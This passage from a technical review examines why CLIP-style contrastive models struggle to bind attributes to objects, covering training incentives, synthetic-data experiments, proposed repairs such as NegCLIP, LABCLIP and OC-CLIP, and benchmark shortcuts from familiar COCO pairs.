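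Lo concludes that the objective gives almost no reward for binding at web scale, but this depends on the last term also being small. If $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is one in 100 million, the first term is about 0.000000007, and the second is smaller than that only if $\Delta-2R$ is at least 19. The model would have to be extremely confident about every caption with different words, which web captions don't allow because many are vague or nearly the same as others. When the model is less confident, the bound allows a larger reward, since binding can also help reject captions that aren't exact swaps.

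Lo's second result concerns models that bind backwards, preferring the swapped caption wherever the original model preferred the correct one. If a model's margin between the two captions is $M$, reversing it changes the loss on a deliberate swap by

$$\log(1+e^{M})-\log(1+e^{-M})=M.$$

Reversal therefore raises the loss by an average of $\pi$ times the mean margin, apart from small error terms. When swaps are rare, even systematically wrong binding raises the loss only slightly, so small accidental effects could lead a model to learn it. This may help explain scores below chance, such as CLIP's 7% on one group of color-shape combinations in Lewis and colleagues' test.

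### What captions leave out

Information about binding helps match an image to its caption only if the caption contains that information. Photographs usually contain far more information than their captions. *Two Effects, One Trigger* calls this an information imbalance and tests how it affects what encoders learn.

The image encoder must embed an image without knowing what the caption will mention. A photograph of a woman in a red coat with a brown dog might come with "a woman and her dog", "a walk in the park" or "my new coat". The best embedding for the image has to be close to those of all its likely captions, so it should mostly represent what people usually mention. The text encoder has an easier task, since most of what a caption says is also visible in the image.

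Schrodi and colleagues tested this explanation on images of handwritten digits that vary in color, size, thickness and other attributes. They varied only the captions. When captions always named the digit but few attributes, the embeddings were much more sensitive to the digit than to the attributes. This bias shrank as captions mentioned more attributes. In another experiment, they trained five models, each on captions that always mentioned a different factor, such as color, and each model became biased toward its own factor. The bias was stronger in the image encoder, as expected.

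The bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention something visible in the image. Overall word frequency doesn't explain it, since attribute words are more common than object words in LAION-2B, a web dataset of two billion captions.

They also trained CLIP models on 12 million real image-caption pairs from the web, cutting the captions to a half or a quarter of their length for some models. Models trained on full captions and models trained on half captions ended with very similar losses, but those trained on full captions were clearly better at retrieval. A low contrastive loss is therefore not a reliable sign of how much a model has learned.

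None of these experiments tests binding, since a model could represent colors strongly without recording which object has which color. But they give a reason to expect little binding from web data. When a caption mentions one object and no attributes, the contrastive objective rewards the image encoder for recognizing that object but not for recording which attributes belong to it.

### Binding with controlled captions

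*Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP* (Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox, 2025) extended the digit images to scenes with two objects. Each image in its dataset, MADMAN, is a black grid of nine cells with a digit in one or two of them. The digits have six attributes: color (seven values), thickness and rotation (three each), and size, swelling and fractures (two each). The caption gives each object's attributes and digit, with "and" between the descriptions when there are two objects.

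Gurung and colleagues then trained small CLIP models from scratch while controlling four properties of the data: how many images contain two objects, how many captions mention both, how many attributes a caption gives per object, and how often one object is salient. A salient object sits in the center of the image, and the caption always mentions it first.

They estimated realistic values from 100 image-caption pairs in a web dataset. About 95% of the images had several objects, and about 90% had a salient object. Captions mentioned about 60% of the objects and gave an average of 0.57 attributes per object. The "ideal" data had two objects in every image and caption, 3.5 attributes per object on average, and no salient objects.

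As usual, the model chooses between a caption and its swap, so chance is 50%. The test counts only images for which the model recognizes the attribute in both objects, so that recognition failures aren't counted as binding failures. In the table, "small" means a batch size of 16 and 32-dimensional embeddings, and "large" means a batch size of 256 and 256-dimensional embeddings.

| Training data | Batch | Embedding | Color | Size | Fractures | Rotation | Swelling | Thickness |
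|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Small | Small | 50% | 54% | 52% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| Realistic | Large | Large | 55% | 65% | 50% | 74% | 55% | 55% |
| Ideal | Small | Small | 95% | 91% | 62% | 92% | 66% | 90% |
| Ideal | Small | Large | 88% | 97% | 60% | 98% | 69% | 96% |
| Ideal | Large | Large | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

With ideal data, the ordinary contrastive loss produced nearly perfect binding in a model with two separate encoders. This is strong evidence against the view that the loss or the architecture makes binding impossible. The models learned to bind without deliberately constructed swaps. The trends were the same for combinations of digit and attribute that Gurung and colleagues left out of training, so the models had done more than memorize the combinations they were trained on.

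They conclude that larger batches and embeddings don't enable binding on realistic data. That is true of color, but rotation reached 74% and size 65%, so scale helped somewhat. It is unclear how far the improvement would continue beyond 256.

### Which properties matter

To separate the effects of the four properties, Gurung and colleagues started with the ideal data and changed one property at a time to its realistic value. They also added hard negatives to the realistic data. The table shows the four attributes that the small model could learn well.

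| Training data (small model) | Color | Size | Rotation | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 95% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Realistic share of two-object images | 84% | 93% | 94% | 92% |
| Realistic share of two-object captions | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| Realistic number of attributes | 51% | 60% | 54% | 56% |
| Realistic share of salient objects | 56% | 57% | 62% | 58% |
| All realistic | 50% | 54% | 51% | 50% |
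| All realistic, with swapped captions added | 77% | 76% | 75% | 62% |
| All realistic, with swapped captions and similar images added | 73% | 77% | 87% | 64% |

Sparse attributes and salient objects each removed most of the binding on their own. Leaving the second object out of 40% of the captions did not harm binding.

Binding improved as captions mentioned more attributes, up to about 3.5 per object, and then got worse. Captions with very few attributes rarely specify which attribute belongs to which object. When a caption has many, its list of concepts is so specific that it fits only one image in the batch, so the model can match the two without using the pairing. Gurung and colleagues suggest a similar reason why the models recognized color easily but often failed to bind it in less favorable data. Color has seven values, so knowing which colors and digits are present is often enough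 to find the right caption.

The result for salient objects is harder to interpret. The proposed explanation is a shortcut in which the model represents mainly the salient object. But in the run that made only this property realistic, every caption still described both objects, so omitted descriptions can't be the cause. Instead, the object described first was usually the one in the center of the image. A model could learn to match the first few attributes in the caption to whatever is in the center, without connecting them to a digit. This would work in training but fail on test images with no digit in the center. This shortcut may be less useful for real photographs, where salient objects aren't so neatly arranged.

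Hard negatives raised color binding from 50% to 77%, a large improvement but well short of the 95% reached with ideal data and no hard negatives. One reason may be that many realistic captions don't give both objects attributes that can be swapped. If captions give 0.57 attributes per object, independently for each object, at most a third of two-object captions describe both objects. Hard negatives also showed limited benefits on photographs. *Auto-Comp* (2026) found that their gains barely carried over to a second binding test, and *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that they often harm generalization to natural data.

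### Why binding can pay without exact swaps

With ideal data, the small model learned to bind four attributes with at least 90% accuracy. This is surprising given the incentive calculation, because exact swaps must have been very rare in batches of 16. Suppose every caption gave the color, size and rotation of both digits. One object then has 10 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 420 possible descriptions, and two objects have 176,400. A caption has seven swapped versions, or 14 if the objects can come in either order, so one of the 15 other captions in the batch would be a swap about once in 840 batches. The gain from binding would be 0.0008 nats. Real MADMAN captions also differ in which attributes they mention, which makes exact swaps much rarer still.

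Binding must have helped in other ways. An image might show a large green 6 and a small red 3, with the wrong caption "small green 6 and large yellow 3". For a bag-of-words model, only "yellow" is evidence against this caption. A model that binds can also use the sizes, since the 6 isn't small and the 3 isn't large. This extra evidence lowers the loss whenever the model would otherwise be unsure. In Lo's bound, such gains fall under the second term.

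The number of values per attribute determines how much this extra evidence matters. If an attribute has $V$ equally common values, a given value appears somewhere in a random two-object image with probability $1-(1-1/V)^2$, and on a particular object with probability $1/V$.

| Number of values | Images with the value anywhere | Images where a given object has it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (size) | 75% | 50% |
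| 7 (color) | 27% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The word "large" rules out a quarter of the images without binding and half with it. For an attribute with 1,000 values, recognition alone rules out 99.8% of the images, and binding can at most halve the few that remain. Binding never contributes more than a factor of two per attribute word, while recognition contributes more as the vocabulary grows. MADMAN has a vocabulary of 33 words, and CLIP's has about 49,000 word pieces. CLIP trains with larger batches, so it has more captions to rule out, but MADMAN probably still makes binding look more rewarding than it is in training on web data.

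### Learning a rule for unseen objects

A model could learn to bind every pair in its training data and still fail on new ones. Earlier experiments by Uselis and colleagues suggest CLIP has this problem, since a small network could predict which concepts were readable from CLIP's embeddings of unseen objects but almost never which concepts went together. They then trained models from scratch to test whether embeddings can follow a more regular rule.

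Their objects have two or three concepts with up to 50 values each, and a scene contains one or two objects. Most scenes are lists of symbols, so there is no image to interpret. One transformer embeds the scene and another embeds a query, which names a single concept or a single object. Each has about 20 million parameters and outputs a vector of 512 numbers. The researchers trained them to match scenes to queries by cosine similarity, using only some of the possible objects. The test scenes contain only the remaining objects, whose individual concepts had all appeared in training. A model passes if it ranks the objects in the scene above objects formed by swapping their concepts.

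Recognition of concepts generalized early. Binding required more coverage, meaning a larger share of the possible objects in the training data.

| Possible objects | Coverage needed for reliable binding | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 50% | 200 |
| 2,500 | about 30% | 750 |
| 125,000 | between 30% and 40% | 37,500 to 50,000 |

In the largest setting, accuracy rose from below chance at 30% coverage to nearly perfect at 40%. Uselis and colleagues emphasize that the required share falls as the number of possible objects grows, but the required number of objects rises steeply. The table also suggests that CLEVR's 24 colored shapes are too few for a model to learn a general rule.

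### Products of concept vectors

The models that generalized had much simpler embeddings than CLIP. Small networks could predict their embeddings of unseen objects well enough for probes to identify the objects. To find the form of the rule, Uselis and colleagues fitted several formulas to the embeddings. A plain sum of concept vectors predicted the concepts but not the objects. Adding a product for each object helped, and the best formula used one product for the whole scene. For two objects with colors $a_1,a_2$ and shapes $b_1,b_2$, it is

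$$f\approx u_{a_1}+u_{b_1}+u_{a_2}+u_{b_2}+v^{(1)}_{a_1}\odot v^{(1)}_{b_1}\odot v^{(2)}_{a_2}\odot v^{(2)}_{b_2},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry and the number in brackets marks the first or second object. The sum records which concepts are present, and the product depends on how they pair up, even for new combinations.

Without the markers for first and second object, a scene and its swap would have the same representation, since each would be the product of the same four vectors. The product also mixes the two objects rather than adding a vector for each, so these models learned a different structure from CLIP's rough sums of object vectors.

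Across about 500 models, those that bound unseen objects more accurately also fitted the product formula better. This is partly expected, because if a model's embeddings of unseen objects are erratic, no formula fitted to familiar objects could predict them. The correlation shows that successful models follow a regular rule that products can approximate, but other regular rules might fit as well.

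The results also held when the image encoder learned from the pixels of actual images. The images showed squares with colored borders, with 50 colors for the squares and 50 for the borders. Visual noise and overlapping squares did not change the outcome.

Unlike in CLIP's training, the queries included hard negatives, among them objects with exchanged attributes, so the loss rewarded binding at every step. The experiment therefore shows that two separate encoders can learn a general binding rule when the loss rewards it, but gives little evidence that they would learn one from ordinary captions. The queries also named only one object at a time, so the query encoder never had to represent two objects in one vector, whereas CLIP's text encoder must do so for "a red cube and a blue sphere". MADMAN is better evidence on both points, because its captions describe two objects and its main runs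 used no hard negatives.

### From toy data to web data

Gurung and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only synthetic data. They expect the same relationships on real data, though other factors could overshadow them. The direction of the effects seems likely to carry over, since the reasons for them don't depend on digits, but the exact numbers are much less likely to. For example, the optimum of 3.5 attributes per object depends on the batch size and on having six attributes with few values each.

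Coverage is even harder to translate to web data. Uselis and colleagues chose the training objects at random from a complete grid, so every color occurred with many shapes. On the web, the combinations that appear depend on what objects usually look like. Photographs of yellow bananas are common and purple ones are rare, so a model can usually infer the color from the object. This makes it less useful to learn a rule that treats color and object as independent, and even a dataset with millions of different combinations could provide poor evidence for such a rule.

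The size of the incentive on the web is also unknown. Lo assumes that web captions almost never contain the same words in different pairings, which is plausible for long captions. Short captions could do so more often, especially in product listings, where "black shirt with white collar" and "white shirt with black collar" might both occur. One could estimate how often exact swaps occur by sorting the words of each caption alphabetically and looking for matches, but this would miss the gains from captions that only partly overlap.

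Real data gives some support to the main finding about captions. Long synthetic captions helped Yang and colleagues' CLIP model with swapped attributes. These captions describe attributes in much more detail than the short ones do, and the MADMAN results suggest that this should help when captions are as sparse as those on the web. But the long captions hardly helped with swapped objects, and they differed from the short ones in many other ways, including that a model wrote them.

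## Repairs as tests of the cause

If CLIP fails at binding because training rarely rewards it, rewarding it should help. If the two encoders store the pairing along different directions, a linear map between them should be enough. If one vector can't represent a scene, only a method that keeps more than one vector will work. Researchers have tried all three approaches, mostly to improve the model rather than to test the cause, so many repairs change several things at once.

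### Putting swapped captions in the batch

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP (ViT-B/32) on COCO with hard negatives. A program creates a hard negative from each caption by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases. For example, a caption about a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water becomes one in which the zebra eats and the horse drinks. A batch of $N$ images then has $2N$ captions, and the image-to-text half of the loss trains the model to match each image to its original caption among all $2N$. The swapped captions have no matching image, so the text-to-image half of the loss leaves them out.

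NegCLIP also makes the images in each batch harder to tell apart. For each image, it samples one of the three most similar images in the dataset and adds it to the batch with its own correct and swapped captions.

A model that can't bind must now split its probability between the right caption and the swapped one for every image. This raises half of the loss by log 2, and so the full loss by about 0.35 nats per pair, compared with 0.0002 in the earlier web example.

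Accuracy rose from 62% to 71% on ARO's attribution test, from 63% to 81% on its relation test, and from 46% to 86% on the COCO order test. Fine-tuning on COCO without the negatives raised attribution accuracy to 65%, so the negatives account for about two thirds of the attribution gain. The same fine-tuning lowered accuracy on word order, so the negatives account for all of the gain there.

So training pressure matters, but the largest gain is on spotting scrambled captions, which doesn't require the image. The gain on attributes is much smaller. When Kang and colleagues tested NegCLIP on colored shapes, it scored 22%, the same as CLIP and slightly below chance. The attribute gain also depends on the training setup. *RePair* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on 29,000 COCO images with the same settings for every method, and NegCLIP did worse on ARO attribution than fine-tuning without negatives.

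### Rejecting captions that are still true

In NegCLIP's training, every altered caption is wrong. A model could therefore lower its loss by learning to detect alterations, without checking whether the caption still fits the image. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by adding a third caption that is reworded but still true. For "the crouched cat and the open door", the false caption is "the open cat and the crouched door", and the true rewording is "the open door and the crouched cat".

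A model passes a case if both true captions score higher than the false one. The table shows the results on 28,748 cases. Kamath and colleagues trained the models in the third and fourth rows themselves, starting from CLIP.

| Model | Both true captions win | Only one wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50% | 22% | 29% |
| NegCLIP | 57% | 26% | 17% |
| Fine-tuned with false captions | 61% | 25% | 14% |
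| Fine-tuned with false captions and true rewordings | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| Chance | 33% | 33% | 33% |

NegCLIP leads CLIP by 10 points on the usual two-caption test, and by 7 when the reworded caption must also score higher than the incorrect one. Kamath and colleagues conclude that earlier work significantly overstated the benefits of hard negatives. For swaps, that seems a little harsh, since most of the gain remains. NegCLIP is inconsistent more often than CLIP, but mainly because it is less often wrong about both the original caption and the rewording.

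Their conclusion fits much better when the edit replaces a word. In one example, the caption "brown grass" becomes "blue grass", which is false, or "chestnut grass", which is still true. DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP fine-tuned with such false captions, scores 88% on the two-caption test, compared with 62% for CLIP. When the true rewording must also score higher than the false caption, DAC-LLM gets 49% and CLIP 47%. DAC-LLM gives true rewordings an average similarity of 0.131 with the image, slightly below the 0.134 it gives false captions. It also lowers the average for the original captions from 0.234 to 0.160. This is what one would expect from a model that has learned to detect edits.

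The obvious remedy is to train on true rewordings too. Kamath and colleagues had a language model write one for each of 591,753 COCO captions. For replaced words, training on these rewordings raised the share of cases in which both true captions outscored the false one, from 56% to 58%, and reduced inconsistent answers from 21% to 17%. The consistency didn't transfer between types of edit. A model trained only on swaps and harmless reorderings did poorly on synonyms, and the reverse was also true. This training evidently teaches the model more about particular edits than about what makes a caption true.

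### One matrix between frozen encoders

The probes suggested a cheaper repair. If both embeddings already contain the pairing, nobody needs to retrain the encoders. Koishigarina and colleagues kept them frozen and trained a single matrix $A$ that acts on the caption embedding, so the score becomes

$$s(x,y)=v\cdot Au.$$

They call this LABCLIP. The matrix starts as the identity, which leaves CLIP unchanged, and is trained with the contrastive loss on batches that include swapped captions. In the earlier example with two axes, the right matrix would raise the correct caption's similarity from 0.96 to 1 and lower the swapped caption's to 0.92.

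The table shows how often each model chose the correct caption over the swapped one in new scenes. The last column gives the results for CLIP with all its parameters fine-tuned on the same kind of data.

| Scenes | CLIP | LABCLIP | CLIP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 94% | 100% |

The matrix has about 590,000 entries, compared with 428 million parameters in the full model. No matrix could distinguish a scene from its swap if either encoder mapped both to the same vector, because $(v-v')\cdot A(u-u')$ would then be zero. Neither caption is more plausible in these scenes, so the model can't succeed from the text alone. The matrix's success is the best evidence that the failure on simple scenes comes from misalignment.

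It doesn't show that the encoders follow a common rule, though. The interaction terms of eight colors and three shapes average to zero over each color and each shape, so they span at most (8 − 1)(3 − 1) = 14 dimensions. A matrix acting on 768 dimensions has enough freedom to align each pair individually. For the 115 adjectives and 245 objects of MIT-States, the same formula gives a limit of 27,816 dimensions, so a single matrix could work only if the interaction terms of many pairs were related in the same way in both encoders.

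The gains on photographs are smaller. Trained on COCO, LABCLIP raised accuracy from 63% to 69% on ARO attribution, from 63% to 82% on ARO relations, and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions. NegCLIP, which changes all 151 million parameters of the same CLIP model, reached 71%, 81% and 75%. If training one matrix does almost as well, most of NegCLIP's advantage over CLIP on these tests doesn't require better encoders.

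Some of the gain on photographs may not be binding at all. Let $m$ be the average image embedding. Then

$$v\cdot Au=m\cdot Au+(v-m)\cdot Au,$$

and the first term is the same for every image. It scores the caption alone, so training can use it to penalize captions that merely sound odd. ARO is vulnerable to this because text-only models do well on it. The SugarCrepe result is more convincing, since its designers balanced the cases against two such models.

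LABCLIP did slightly worse than CLIP at classifying single objects on ImageNet and CIFAR. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that the matrix moves the embeddings toward a structure that is useful for binding but less useful for telling objects apart in general.

*Flow-CLIP* (2026) adds a trained, image-dependent correction to frozen CLIP's scores. When both methods were trained on Conceptual Captions, it beat LABCLIP on all four ARO tests and on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes, but not on swapped objects. Part of its lead may come from its use of generated captions. When trained on COCO, it averaged 85.9% on ARO, and also adapting the encoders raised this only to 86.4%. Frozen CLIP therefore seems to contain most of the information these particular tests require.

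### Comparing words with patches

Kang and colleagues kept the vectors of all word pieces and image patches because of their impossibility argument against single vectors. They computed the cosine similarity of each word piece with each patch, which gives a table with one row per word piece and one column per patch. A small convolutional network reads the table as if it were an image and outputs a score.

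Words such as "left of" match no particular patch, so their rows contain little useful information. Kang and colleagues replaced each of these rows with a fixed random pattern so the network can identify which relation the caption mentions. They trained the network on about 20,000 samples, each with a correct image-caption pair, a hard negative caption, and a hard negative image.

| Test | CLIP (ViT-B/16) | NegCLIP | Similarity maps, COCO training | Chance |
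|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored shapes (CLEVR-bind) | 20% | 22% | 40% | 25% |
| Natural colors | 63% | 79% | 96% | 50% |
| ARO attribution | 62% | 72% | 68% | 50% |
| Object positions (WhatsUp) | 31% | 33% | 64% | 25% |

The similarity maps helped most with positions and the colors of fruits and vegetables, but NegCLIP still scored higher on ARO attribution. A version for free-form captions scored 64% on SugarCrepe's swapped objects, compared with 60% for CLIP.

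This doesn't isolate the single vector as the cause, because the repair also adds a learned scorer and hard negatives, and LABCLIP achieved a similar gain on ARO attribution with single vectors. The evidence that the single vector is the cause is stronger for positions. LLaVA also distinguished left from right almost perfectly when it received the patch vectors, but not when it received only the summary vector.

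Keeping the patches isn't enough by itself either. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) compares words with patches without training. It improved FG-CLIP, a model whose training already included image regions, by 19.8 points on ARO attribution and 11.0 on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes. It worked less well on ordinary CLIP, probably because CLIP's training aligns whole images with whole captions and leaves the patches poorly aligned with individual words. Consistent with this, Kang and colleagues found that words for an object often had low similarity with the patches that showed it.

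### Matching one object at a time

CLIP is good at naming the color and shape of a single object, so one repair is to split a scene and its caption into objects before comparing them.

Assouel, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *Object-centric Binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining*, did this with a model called OC-CLIP. A language model first splits the caption into objects, such as "red apple" and "blue car", and the relations between them. The text encoder embeds each object phrase separately. The phrases compete for image patches, and each phrase gets a "slot", a weighted average of the patches it wins. Extra slots absorb image content that the caption doesn't mention. The image-caption score is the sum of each phrase's similarity to its slot and a learned score for each relation.

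One experiment fine-tuned OC-CLIP and ordinary CLIP on the same data and compared them on computer-generated scenes of two textured animals. The test used pairs of animals from training, and the models had to reject captions with swapped textures.

| Share of animal pairs in training | CLIP, no swaps | CLIP, best result with swaps | OC-CLIP, no swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 78% | 90% |
| 50% | 69% | 78% | 94% |
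| 70% | 70% | 86% | 97% |

OC-CLIP beat a CLIP model fine-tuned on similar data by 16.5 points on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes. Assouel and colleagues describe the method as needing no additional hard negatives, which is true for attributes, but the loss for relations includes versions of the caption with subject and object swapped.

They suspect that CLIP levels off because one vector has to represent the whole scene, but other results make a strict limit unlikely. Koishigarina and colleagues' fully fine-tuned CLIP reached 100% on similar animal scenes, and the MADMAN models, given suitable captions, achieved almost perfect binding with one vector per image. The experiment better supports the claim that separate slots make binding easier to learn from few examples.

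*No Hard Negatives Required* also objects that OC-CLIP leaves most of the binding to the language model. This is true for the text, because the parser attaches "red" to "apple" before the text encoder receives anything, but OC-CLIP still has to find the image patches that belong to each phrase. According to *Lost in the Slots* (2026), earlier work has not established that existing object-centric methods are enough to fix binding failures in practice.

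Zhou, Gao and Shu (2026), in *ConstraintMatch*, avoided training altogether. They cut each image into 13 overlapping regions and compare each region with the object and its attributes separately. Let $a_{kj}$ be the similarity of region $j$ with the $k$-th of $K$ words for an object. The method computes

$$\Delta=\frac1K\sum_k\max_j a_{kj}-\max_j\frac1K\sum_k a_{kj}.$$

The first term matches each word to its own best region, while the second matches all the words to one shared region. Suppose the image shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and the caption mentions a blue cube. In this example with invented numbers, "cube" has similarity 0.3 with the region around the cube and 0.1 with the region around the sphere, and the values for "blue" are reversed. Matching the words separately gives 0.3 and matching them to a shared region gives 0.2, so $\Delta$ is 0.1. For "red cube", both words match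 the same region best, so $\Delta$ is zero. The method subtracts a multiple of the average $\Delta$ from the ordinary score, after correcting for gaps that would arise by chance.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to two recent embedding models with about two billion parameters. ARO attribution rose from 69% to 75% for Qwen3-VL-Embedding and from 67% to 77% for CORE-Embedding. The starting scores are only a few points above the original CLIP's. The gains show that much of the pairing can be recovered from where things are, using the same frozen encoder, but they leave open whether a single vector could also encode it.

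A third result shows a much larger gain but provides little evidence about CLIP's image encoder. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) took the images that CLIP ranked highest for a description and reranked them by matching objects one to one. The right image came first for 68% of descriptions of simple shapes, up from 5%. But the reranking step represents each candidate image by text embeddings of its annotated objects, so it compares the description with a correct list of the image's contents.

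### Shorter captions as targets

*No Hard Negatives Required* changes the text that images are matched to. It argues that long captions make binding unnecessary, much as Gurung and colleagues suggested for captions with many attributes. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is harder to match correctly without binding, because other images may well contain a couch and something red.

Suppose this is true of one image in 1,000 (an invented rate), and the couch itself isn't red. A batch of 768 images then contains 0.77 of these natural hard negatives on average. At the earlier rate of one exact swap in 100 million captions, the same batch would contain 0.000008 swaps. Training on short phrases can therefore reward binding thousands of times more often, without anyone writing a false caption.

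The method, C²LIP, fine-tunes SigLIP. A standard parser extracts the noun phrases from each caption, and one loss trains the image embedding to match every phrase from its own caption and none from other captions. A second loss uses each phrase to select relevant image patches and matches the phrase with their average. This patch step is used only in training, so the finished model still compares one image vector with one caption vector.

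C²LIP had the best results of the compared models on SugarCrepe and its successor SugarCrepe++, with better retrieval and a modest loss on ImageNet. This supports the idea that the training targets are a large part of the problem. It also counts against the paper's second diagnosis, that pooling a scene into one vector completely destroys the pairing, because the finished model still pools. Linear probes can also recover the pairing from CLIP's pooled vectors.

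### Comparing the gains

The table shows results on the two tests that most of the methods share. Each arrow points from the unrepaired model's score to the repaired model's score. The base models differ, so the gains are easier to compare than the final scores.

| Repair | Base model | Uses swapped captions in training | ARO attribution | SugarCrepe swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegCLIP | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | Yes | 63% → 71% | 62% → 75% |
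| LABCLIP, COCO | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | Yes | 63% → 69% | 62% → 74% |
| LABCLIP, web captions | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | Yes | 63% → 68% | 62% → 68% |
| False captions and true rewordings | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | Yes | 61% → 73% | – |
| Similarity maps | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Yes | 62% → 68% | 60% → 64% (objects) |
| ABE-CLIP | FG-CLIP, ViT-B/16 | No training | +19.8 points | +11.0 points (attributes) |
| OC-CLIP | OpenCLIP, fine-tuned | For relations only | – | +16.5 points (attributes) |
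| ConstraintMatch | Qwen3-VL-Embedding | No training | 69% → 75% | – |
| ConstraintMatch | CORE-Embedding | No training | 67% → 77% | – |

Very different repairs produce gains of similar size on ARO, so it is hard to use ARO to choose between causes. A gain on ARO is also weak evidence of improvement on other tests. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) introduces a model fine-tuned on COCO that raises the ARO average from 48.5% to 86.9%, but the average over 16 benchmarks only from 52.1% to 57.8%. Several of these benchmarks, including ARO and SugarCrepe, take their images from COCO or Visual Genome, so even the smaller gain may partly reflect resemblance to the training data.

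### Familiar pairs

In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested whether repaired models bind new attribute-object pairs or remember pairs from training. They built synthetic scenes in which all, some, or none of the pairs had occurred in training. Accuracy fell steadily from the first group to the last for all nine versions of CLIP they tested.

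They then compared ARO's attribution captions with the pairs that occur in COCO, where many repairs get their training data. The correct captions overlap with COCO's pairs 79.8% of the time, and the swapped captions only 41.8% of the time. A model could exploit this without using the image, by preferring whichever caption contains a familiar pair and guessing when the captions tie. If the percentages are shares of captions, its accuracy would be

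$$50\%+\frac{79.8\%-41.8\%}{2}=69\%.$$

LABCLIP scored 69% after training on COCO, and NegCLIP scored 71%. This doesn't prove that either model uses the shortcut, but their ARO attribution scores are no longer clear evidence of binding. The same doubt applies to the model trained on true rewordings and to the similarity maps, which were also trained on COCO. Training LABCLIP on web captions instead doesn't remove the doubt, because common pairs such as green grass presumably occur there too.

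Testing only cases where all the pairs occur in COCO, or none do, avoids the shortcut. Peng and colleagues found that this changes the ranking of the methods. Only about 345 of ARO's 28,748 cases (1.2%) contain no COCO pair, so the test of entirely new pairs is small. Accuracy also fell from seen to unseen pairs on two other benchmarks with real images, though the results were noisier.

This objection applies less to ABE-CLIP and ConstraintMatch. Their encoders may favor familiar pairs, but the gain over the same encoder can't come from fine-tuning on COCO. LABCLIP's result on colored shapes is also still evidence of misalignment, since a preference for familiar captions can't identify the right one when both contain equally familiar pairs. The drop on unseen pairs casts doubt on the claim that one matrix, or a round of fine-tuning, teaches CLIP to bind in general. One would expect this drop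 if CLIP's interaction terms follow no simple rule, as Uselis and colleagues suggest.
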